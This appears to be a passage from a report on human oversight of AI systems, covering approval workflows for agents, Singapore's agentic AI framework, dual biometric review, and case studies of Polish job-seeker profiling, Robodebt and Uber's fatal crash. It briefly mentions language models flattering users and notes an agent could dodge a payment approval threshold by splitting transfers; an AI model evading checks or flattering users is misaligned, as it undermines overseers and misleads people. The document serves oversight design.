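The strongest objection is that better agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. Steady improvement would mean an overseer is needed less often, but it would not make her job easier. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the caseworker would see one about every eight hours, among nearly a thousand harmless ones, and would very likely miss it. At that error rate, the office would do better to work out which actions could cause serious harm and have her check only those.

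### Fewer approval requests, with more thought for each

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that deliberately slow approval. An overseer might record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about her approval, such as what assumption it rests on. Initial evidence suggests people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so an office should expect complaints.

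These steps are practical only if there are fewer requests. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend defining what the agent may do without approval, letting software check anything that needs no judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. Their other proposals include breaks, rotation between tasks, practice without AI and planted errors.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives organisations similar advice. It first announced its guidance in January 2026, as Computer Weekly reported, and the current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It describes four levels of human involvement:

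- a person approves every action
- the agent needs approval at significant steps, and the person can take over at any time
- the agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures
- the agent works without approval, and people may audit its actions later.

The choice between these levels depends largely on what the agent could damage. IMDA advises requiring approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and when an agent behaves unusually. Approval requests should state the risk clearly and briefly, without long logs. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the supervisor to give a written reason for approving or refusing. If the supervisor is unreachable, the system should block the action by default.

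IMDA also prefers technical limits to instructions, at least for riskier actions. An agent without access to a payment tool cannot make a payment, however it interprets its goal. This fits the broader argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) that risks to people rise as users give up more control.

The framework includes a case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent that the Chinese technology company Tencent uses internally. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can require approval again. Permanent approvals reduce interruptions, but one careless click can authorise the same action for months, so someone should regularly review the list of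 permanent approvals.

The benefits office could sort its agent's 120 hourly requests in the same way:

| Type of action | Requests per hour | Check | Caseworker's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading records | 84 | None at the time | None |
| Making reversible edits to records | 30 | Three batches of ten, six minutes each | 18 minutes |
| Sending letters or changing payments | 6 | Individual approval, four minutes each | 24 minutes |

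She now spends 42 minutes of each hour on approvals and has 18 left for breaks and for checking a sample of the agent's other work. This leaves her little time for anything else, so the office should account for her time when it estimates how much labour the agent saves. The arrangement also requires that the agent be unable to send records outside the office, since letting it read them would otherwise not be harmless, and that no edit have irreversible effects before she has reviewed its batch.

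### Two people for each face match

The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric match, such as one between a face on a station camera and a face on a watchlist. The second check helps most when the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, one reviewer would let through 100, while two whose mistakes were unrelated would let through ten. But if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and usually follows it, the number will stay close to 100. Real results will probably fall between ten and 100, because a poor image or a close resemblance can mislead both people.

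The interface should therefore hide each reviewer's answer and block any action until both have decided. The draft European standard has headings on reviewers' independence, their competence, the interface, and documentation, so it may eventually specify how to do this.

With a second check, reviewers also reject more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them by mistake, both will confirm only 81%. The second check also takes time. If a man will leave the station in four minutes and each check takes 90 seconds, two checks in sequence leave one minute for an officer to reach him. Running both checks at the same time leaves two and a half minutes and makes it easier to keep the reviewers' answers separate.

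The exceptions, for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, cover many of the public bodies most likely to use such systems. Where a law waives the second check, the rest of Article 14 still applies, so someone must be able to understand and disregard a match. A police force exempt from the second check could still use it for matches that might lead to an arrest, and use one reviewer where an officer would only ask for identification.

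### Accountability for the whole process

Financial firms have already found approval hard to sustain. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had told the Bank of England the model was breaking down as their use of AI grew. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that in May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard-setter, considered checks on individual outputs inadequate and thought it more important that someone remain accountable for the whole process.

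A caseworker who receives 120 requests an hour cannot hire a colleague, narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off for a month. A director can do all of these things, and is more likely to if a regulator will hold her responsible for the results. Making the caseworker the main safeguard gives directors less reason to act.

But accountability alone does not help anyone see an error. Passi and Singh warn that people can remain formally accountable while losing sight of how agents reach decisions, which makes them better placed to take the blame than to prevent harm. They are writing about users, but a director who receives only a monthly count of completed tasks is in much the same position. Accountability also comes late for the person affected. If a tenant is evicted in March after a wrongful refusal, it does little for the tenant if the director loses her job in June.

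Some harms also extend across firms. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when AI agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports the committee's warning that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market volatility. Each firm might have an accountable executive who had followed the rules, but none of these executives would answer for the combined effect.

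The FSB's final guidance, published in October, gives people a larger role at particular points than the officials' remarks in May suggested. It calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that make an agent seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. UK firms would do well to read the guidance alongside *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out the expectations of the FCA, the country's financial conduct regulator.

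A bank could combine the two approaches. Suppose its agent makes 5,000 payments a day, of which 50 exceed £10,000. Approving those 50 at five minutes each takes a little over four hours, which one person can manage. Automatic limits and a daily sample would cover the rest. A named executive would choose the £10,000 threshold and be accountable for it. She should apply it to the total each recipient gets, because otherwise an agent could avoid approval by splitting a £12,000 payment into two of £6,000.

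## Assigning the overseer and giving that person authority

An executive can answer for a system as a whole, but someone else has to look at its outputs. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) observes that many companies give this job to an existing employee. The role varies considerably between workplaces.

| Who oversees | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
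| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front-line caseworker | Checks eligibility scores | Knows the rules and can phone the claimant | Also has to clear the day's claims |
| Clinician | Accepts or dismisses marks on a scan | Can judge the output on medical grounds | Has other patients waiting |
| Line manager | Approves a shortlist of job applicants | Can change how the team works | Rarely reads the underlying files |
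| Safety driver | Takes over a test car in an emergency | Can act within seconds | Has long periods with nothing to do |
| Remote operator | Watches several driverless vehicles from a control room | Can help many vehicles | Sees only what the cameras show |
| Outside contractor | Reviews posts that software has flagged | Is available at short notice | Has little influence over the client |

### Experts in the work or full-time overseers

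An overseer who knows the field can judge the output itself. The EDPS gives the examples of MRI scans and credit scores, where a person without training in radiology or finance may have no grounds for disagreeing with the system. But experts usually have other work to do. For example, a caseworker who stops to question one score must still decide the rest of her claims.

Professional experience does not guarantee that people will put fairness first. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how 1,400 professionals used AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Participants showed no preference for fair recommendations over unfair ones, and they tended to favour the company's interests even when these were only implicit.

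Full-time overseers have more distance from the daily work, and they see enough outputs to learn where the system tends to fail. However, they stop practising the work they judge. Someone who has not decided a claim in three years may miss what a caseworker would notice at once.

A benefits office can divide oversight between its caseworkers, who would override individual scores, and a dedicated overseer, who would read those overrides, check a sample of other claims and have the power to halt the system. Caseworkers could take turns as the overseer for six months each, which would keep their knowledge of claims fresh. According to a proposal by Laux that the EDPS summarises, rotation also gives overseers less time to grow attached to the interests of the organisation or its provider.

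### In-house staff or contractors

Contractors can cover nights and sudden peaks in work, and they have no personal stake in a system that the client's managers chose. Their ability to oversee it well depends on their working conditions. The EDPS gives the example of content moderation, which large technology companies often outsource. Moderators have seconds to judge each flagged post, including images of violence and child abuse, and often get no mental health support.

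McClune writes that companies have laid off senior staff to pay for AI, then hired them back as contractors, often at a higher rate, to supervise the software that replaced them. She gives no figures for how common this is. These contractors have the expertise for the job, but they have lost some of their standing, because a client can get rid of a troublesome contractor by not renewing the contract.

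McClune also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They were helping to train a model, not overseeing one in use, but people a deployer hires for repetitive checking could easily use AI to do their work too.

Hiring an agency does not remove the deployer's duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. For decisions as serious as refusing benefits, it is safer for contractors to do first checks and for employees to hold the power to stop the system.

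### Poland's profiling of job seekers

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on their answers to 24 questions. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, lost access to most training and job schemes and could not appeal. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in this profile, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

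The counsellor who conducted the interview could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports, from a 2015 ministry document, that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it. Other published figures for the share of cases changed are higher, but still below 4%.

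Automation bias is not a good explanation on its own, because the job centres had a low opinion of the tool. Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020) describes a 2016 ministry survey of 327 centres, in which about 45% said profiling did not help them direct support better and 80% wanted the rules changed.

Working conditions discouraged counsellors from overriding the software. A counsellor who changed a profile had to take the time to type a justification, and saw an on-screen warning that the software recorded every change. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and by December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

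In its handbook, the ministry also advised counsellors that they could change a profile when a job seeker's attitude did not match the answers. This advice presents the override mainly as a way to catch dishonest job seekers, but counsellors also needed it to correct for a bad questionnaire.

Counsellors did influence the results in less visible ways. The list of 22 reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later study of the Polish case, finds that counsellors used such workarounds while reluctant to correct the tool openly. The official record therefore understated how much people shaped the outcomes, and the ministry could not learn from the unrecorded changes.

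At the Polish override rate of 0.58%, staff in the benefits office would override about two of their 400 daily scores, although 12 are wrong. Nobody knows how many Polish profiles were wrong, so this rate doesn't measure how many errors counsellors missed. But the Polish case shows that staff can leave a formal power to override almost unused for reasons that have little to do with the interface. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on Polish staff under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and a provider can design only the technology.

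Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of the scheme in 2018, and parliament abolished profiling the following year.

### Robodebt and its targets

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2016 to 2019. It compared the income welfare recipients had reported to Centrelink, the social security agency, with income data from the tax office, and it often turned a mismatch into a debt notice. The scheme commonly spread a person's annual income evenly across all fortnights, although benefits depended on the income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits.

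Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to internal policies and performance targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Under those targets, employees who took the time to check doubtful debts would have fallen behind.

The EDPS presents the case as a failure of fitting intentions, since staff had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override a notice. That is partly fair, but managers had set the targets that shaped those intentions, and more conscientious recruits would have faced the same pressure. Overriding notices one at a time would also have left the averaging method in place, and in late 2019 the government accepted that it could not lawfully base debts on averaged income alone. Staff therefore needed a way to challenge the method, and someone with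 the power to suspend it had to consider those challenges.

### Uber's fatal test-car crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

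The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time the label changed. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second at that point, because of concerns about false alarms, and relied on the driver to step in. The driver got no alert during that second, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

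The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

The investigators also heavily criticised Uber. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests. A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, yet the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash.

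| | Safety driver | Uber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they controlled | Her attention, the steering wheel and the brake | The software, the alerts, the size of the crew and the supervision of drivers |
| NTSB's findings | Probable cause: she failed to monitor the road because of her phone | Contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision and too little protection against complacency |
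| Criminal outcome | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' supervised probation | No charges |

Prosecutors had originally charged the driver with negligent homicide. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports. Still, the NTSB placed the driver's failure ahead of other factors by naming it as the probable cause. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this surprising because the NTSB accepted that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation. The criticism is partly right, since some loss of attention was predictable and Uber should have planned for it. But streaming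 a show throughout a drive is much worse than an ordinary lapse in attention.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made changes that the driver in the crash could not have made. It put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

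### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Designers, managers and software share control of the system, but the public and the courts focus on the person at the controls, who then answers for failures she could not have prevented.

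The design of the role can make such failures likely. The EDPS quotes Elish's point that people perform badly when they "must jump into an emergency situation at the last minute". Elish's example is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from automated systems.

The Uber case supports part of Elish's argument. Only the driver faced criminal charges, although the company had removed her colleague, the car's backup braking and any early warning. But she controlled whether she used her phone, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for her inattention. Elish's argument does explain why nobody at Uber faced charges for the decisions that left one distracted person as the last safeguard.

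Robodebt fits this argument less well. In 2023 an Australian royal commission mainly criticized ministers and senior officials, perhaps because the harm came from a policy applied to hundreds of thousands of people, so no single employee stood out as the operator. The argument seems to apply best to sudden accidents with one visible operator.

In Poland, fear of blame influenced counsellors' decisions before anything went wrong. Counsellors had to justify any change to a profile in writing, under their own names, but did not have to explain accepting one, even if it was wrong. Accepting a profile was therefore the safer choice for a counsellor, even when she thought the profile was wrong.

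The AI Act's fines for inadequate oversight fall on providers and deployers, so a caseworker would not have to pay one. But individuals can still face criminal charges, as happened in Arizona, or professional discipline, as a doctor might. An employer can reduce the blame-shifting that Green warns about by investigating the whole oversight arrangement after a failure. The EDPS suggests that when a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts, as well as why the controller failed to act.

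### What an assignment must state

An employer should put the assignment in writing before the system goes live. If the document only makes a caseworker "responsible for human oversight", she may learn what that meant after something has gone wrong. The benefits office could write something like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Name and deputy | One named caseworker per shift and one named deputy. If both are away, refusals wait. |
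| Cases covered | All refusals, and all claims from self-employed people |
| Power to override | She may change any score without a manager's approval, giving a one-line reason. |
| Power to stop | She may halt scoring for the rest of the day. Only the director may restart it sooner. |
| Whom to alert | The dedicated overseer on the same day, and the compliance officer if the problem continues |
| Protection | An override made in good faith never counts against her, even if it proves wrong. |

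A deputy matters because the overseer will sometimes be ill or on holiday. Without a named deputy, the system will probably keep running with no overseer.

Overseers must be able to use their power to override in practice. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites the European Data Protection Board's position that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". An organisation would struggle to defend itself against that charge if its managers forbade staff to use a power granted in their job description, as some managers in Poland did.

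A numerical trigger helps the overseer use her power to stop the system. The office might tell her to halt scoring if she finds five wrong scores among the first 50 claims of the day, which is more than three times the usual error rate. She could still stop it for other reasons, but she would not have to justify a stop at that level. The office also needs a plan for deciding claims by hand while scoring is stopped. Otherwise she will hesitate, knowing that a stop leaves claimants without money.

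The list of people to alert should include someone who is not responsible for meeting output targets. A Centrelink employee who doubted the averaging method would have got little help from a manager whose results depended on the number of notices issued.

Protection must cover small penalties as well as dismissal. Suppose each caseworker has a target of 80 claims a day, with about five minutes for each, and an override takes five minutes longer. Three overrides would leave a caseworker about three claims short. The shortfall is small, but only caseworkers who override the system will have it, and it will show up in every monthly report. The office could credit the extra time or drop the target for overseers. The EU's Platform Work Directive provides this protection on the digital platforms it covers, but most other employers would have to promise it to overseers themselves.

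The protection should also apply when an override turns out to be wrong. A caseworker who reads the file and approves a claim against the system's advice will sometimes be mistaken. If the office punishes her for that but never examines the wrong scores she accepted, she will learn to accept more of them. Recording a short reason for every override and for a sample of accepted refusals would treat the two choices more equally. The protection should not excuse someone who never opens the file or who watches television at work.

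### Colleagues, developers and claimants

A written assignment covers one person and that person's powers. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight also depends on relationships between people. She accepts that good system design helps, but draws on sociological research in fields such as radiology and policing to argue that professionals develop their judgement partly by working with others. On her account, overseers therefore need good relations with one another, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect.

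Banks thinks AI could weaken the first of these. A professional who sees a precise-looking risk score or a fluent answer may feel no need to ask a colleague. Language models also tend to agree with their users. Banks cites a study in which leading models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users trusted such models more. Someone used to this agreement may become less willing to hear a colleague's criticism.

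This is an opinion piece and does not directly test whether overseers who talk to each other more catch more errors. The Uber crash gives its argument some support, since a second person in the car could have watched the road or noticed the driver's phone. But relationships can also make oversight worse. In the Polish case, managers' disapproval was one reason counsellors did not correct profiles, so regular contact with colleagues will help only if people can disagree openly.

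The benefits office could hold a short weekly meeting where caseworkers compare difficult claims and discuss overrides that proved wrong. It could also ask the provider to send a named engineer once a month. Banks notes that professionals can help developers by correcting data and monitoring models. A caseworker who has seen her reports lead to a fix has good reason to send more.

Claimants are often the quickest source of corrections. The Polish ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer choices from job seekers to stop them from manipulating the result, so job seekers could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked or correct it. Reading the recorded income back to a self-employed claimant before a refusal would take a minute or two and could reveal a mistake that neither the file nor the screen shows.

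## Training overseers, and how well trained people catch errors

A caseworker with written authority to change a score still has to recognise a wrong one. Years of deciding claims will help her, but the office also has to teach her which claims the scoring tool tends to get wrong and what its confidence figure means.

A general AI literacy course may be enough for Article 4 of the EU AI Act. It typically explains how AI systems work, how to write a prompt and what data staff should keep out of a chatbot. But a caseworker could get full marks without learning that the scoring tool is wrong about one in ten self-employed claimants.

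### What a course for overseers should cover

| Topic | General AI literacy course | Course for overseers of the benefits tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known failures | AI systems can be wrong or biased | The tool gets 10% of self-employed claims wrong, and what those claims have in common |
| Confidence signals | A fluent answer can be false | How often scores marked "95% confident" have proved right, for each group of claimants |
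| Practice | Trying out a chatbot | Deciding old claims with known outcomes, some of them wrongly scored |
| Overriding and reporting | Whom to ask about the AI policy | Changing a score, halting the tool and filing a report, on a copy of the live system |
| Refreshers | Perhaps once a year | After any update that changes the tool's errors or its screen |

The office can find the AI's known failures in the provider's instructions for use and in the results of its own trial. Overseers who know these failures can look for them instead of checking everything. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants were more positive about using the AI's known weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points than about regrading every answer.

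The EDPS recommends that systems show confidence scores, but an overseer also needs to know how far to trust them. Suppose the benefits tool marks many claims "95% confident". If the tool is right about 98 of every 100 such claims from employees but only 90 of every 100 from self-employed people, the score understates its accuracy for employees and overstates it for self-employed people. The office can calculate these rates from old claims and keep them beside the screen.

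Practice sets should contain more errors than normal work does. At the usual 3%, a set of 50 claims would contain one or two wrong scores. Trainers could plant ten, tell trainees they have done so, and finish with a day at the normal rate so that nobody leaves expecting an error in every fifth claim. After each batch, trainees should see which errors they missed and what in the file would have revealed them. Medical schools have begun to combine teaching and practice in a similar way. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

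Trainees should also practise overriding the system and stopping it completely. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser system could push the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies, partly because of inadequate training, and two aircraft crashed. Caseworkers have far more time than pilots, but they may still hesitate to stop a system if they have never practised doing so.

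Updates to an AI system can make good training misleading. If the provider fixes the errors on self-employed claims but introduces new ones for people with two part-time jobs, a caseworker who follows her old training will still spend three minutes on each self-employed claim and only 34 seconds on each claim from someone with two jobs.

### Physicians who had already taken an AI course

Some of the experiments described here show how trained people perform, but none compares people who took such a course with people who did not, so they can't show how many errors training prevents.

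In a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Half received the chatbot's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores for diagnostic reasoning of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

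According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include some physicians who never saw the bad advice. They also include three patients for whom the advice was sound. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the average loss on the other three was about twice the overall average.

Every participant in the 2025 trial was trained, so it cannot show whether training works. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation because it also recruited physicians with AI training. The 2025 trial does show that 20 hours of largely general training left physicians open to serious mistakes, so an employer cannot treat a certificate from such a course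 as proof of competence.

A benefits office could run the missing comparison cheaply. If it has 40 caseworkers to train, it can randomly choose 20 to train in March and train the rest in April. It can then give all 40 the same test at the end of March, before the second group is trained. The difference in errors caught between the two groups would be a fair estimate of what the course adds.

### Practice with feedback

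The most encouraging result for practical training comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people each worked on six Python programming tasks with an AI agent writing the code. In two of the six tasks, the code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. In one of these, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

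Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects that had usable results. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the participants did much better in the second round.

| Share of hidden-defect tasks in which participants… | Before feedback | After feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made any check beyond the compulsory one | 92% | 91% |
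| Made a check relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked about as often in both rounds but recognised far more of the defects in the second. This suggests that trainers should teach tests for specific failures, such as comparing a self-employed claimant's income before and after expenses, rather than urge people to be careful.

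The experiment had no group that went without feedback, so familiarity with the tasks and software may explain some of the improvement. The researchers did randomise which tasks came first, which rules out a simple difference in difficulty between the rounds as an explanation.

When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. Asking trainees at the end of a course whether they feel ready will therefore reveal very little about whether they are. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These groups were small, however, with only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

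Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, one alarming example in training would not keep a caseworker alert for long, and the office would need to keep planting errors after the course ends.

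### Warnings

Many organisations will try a warning first because it costs almost nothing. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by judging whether they showed more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice that was always wrong for one kind of sample, which had 60% light cells in the first experiment and 60% dark cells in the other two.

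In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases cut mistakes on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%.

The third experiment repeated the warning with 243 people recruited online, and the benefit nearly vanished. Warned participants got 32% of the misleading samples wrong, compared with 35% for those without a warning. People who worked without AI got only 4% wrong, so many warned participants followed bad advice on a task they could have done almost perfectly by themselves. A warning may help caseworkers even less, because they cannot see the right answer just by looking.

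In a Joint Research Centre experiment on hiring and lending, professionals followed unfair AI advice as readily as fair advice, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the unfair AI could lead them to discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. In the design described in the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone, with a "fair" AI that disregarded gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that took them into account.

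Participants tended to favour women without AI, but discriminated against them with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

However, even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. Training therefore has to address bad overrides as well as missed errors, for example by having trainees explain each change they make to a correct score.

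The experiment was artificial, since "job performance" meant adding up numbers for five minutes and participants earned about five euros. Participants' comments may be more useful to a trainer than the exact percentages. They wanted better guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends training, clear guidelines on overriding, and giving people data on their own performance and possible biases.

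### Explanations and richer screens

An AI that gives its reasons may not be easier to check, though many developers hope it will be. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for described patients, with and without machine recommendations. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall, and wrong recommendations made the choices worse when they came with short, easily understood explanations. The system was simple by today's standards, and the researchers judged the choices against a panel of experts, not by how real patients fared.

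Language models can produce much fuller explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw an answer with little or no explanation.

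Little of that gain in accuracy seems to come from catching GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed its wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% of the time when they saw only the answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). Among cases where its answer and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. However, another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

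The worst format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still accepted that diagnosis 63–80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering anything outside it. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer systems also offer ranked lists, and an office could easily mistake one for a safeguard.

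More detail can even make people accept more AI advice without helping them judge it better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Between the first and last interface tested, the share of correct advice they accepted rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode went from 43.8% to 35.4%. The study did not detect a reliable change in the override rate, but it found no sign that richer interfaces helped people tell good advice from bad.

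### Changing what people see, and when

A small change to the workflow has produced a clearer benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 physicians to diagnose six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

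Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9 points). The entry rules in ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* required all of the physicians to have at least ten hours of AI training. The cues therefore helped people who already knew that chatbots make mistakes, presumably because a red light marks which case to doubt.

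The trial cannot show which of the two cues produced the effect. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, a far higher share than in most offices. Where errors are rarer, a traffic light would produce more false alarms for each correct one. The method also works only if the other models do not make the same mistakes as the first. If every available model misjudged irregular income, the light would be green beside the scores that the caseworker most needs to question.

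The evidence is mixed on when to show overseers the AI's advice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers record their own view first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they saw them before forming a hypothesis, and had minimal effect afterwards. Both may be right, since someone who has already made up her mind will gain less from good advice and may also be harmed less by bad advice. For refusals, where the caseworker's main job is to catch errors, the office has more reason to hide the score until she has decided.

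### Whether experience protects people

The best-known experiment on this dates from 2023, before most hospitals had tried language models. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

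| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

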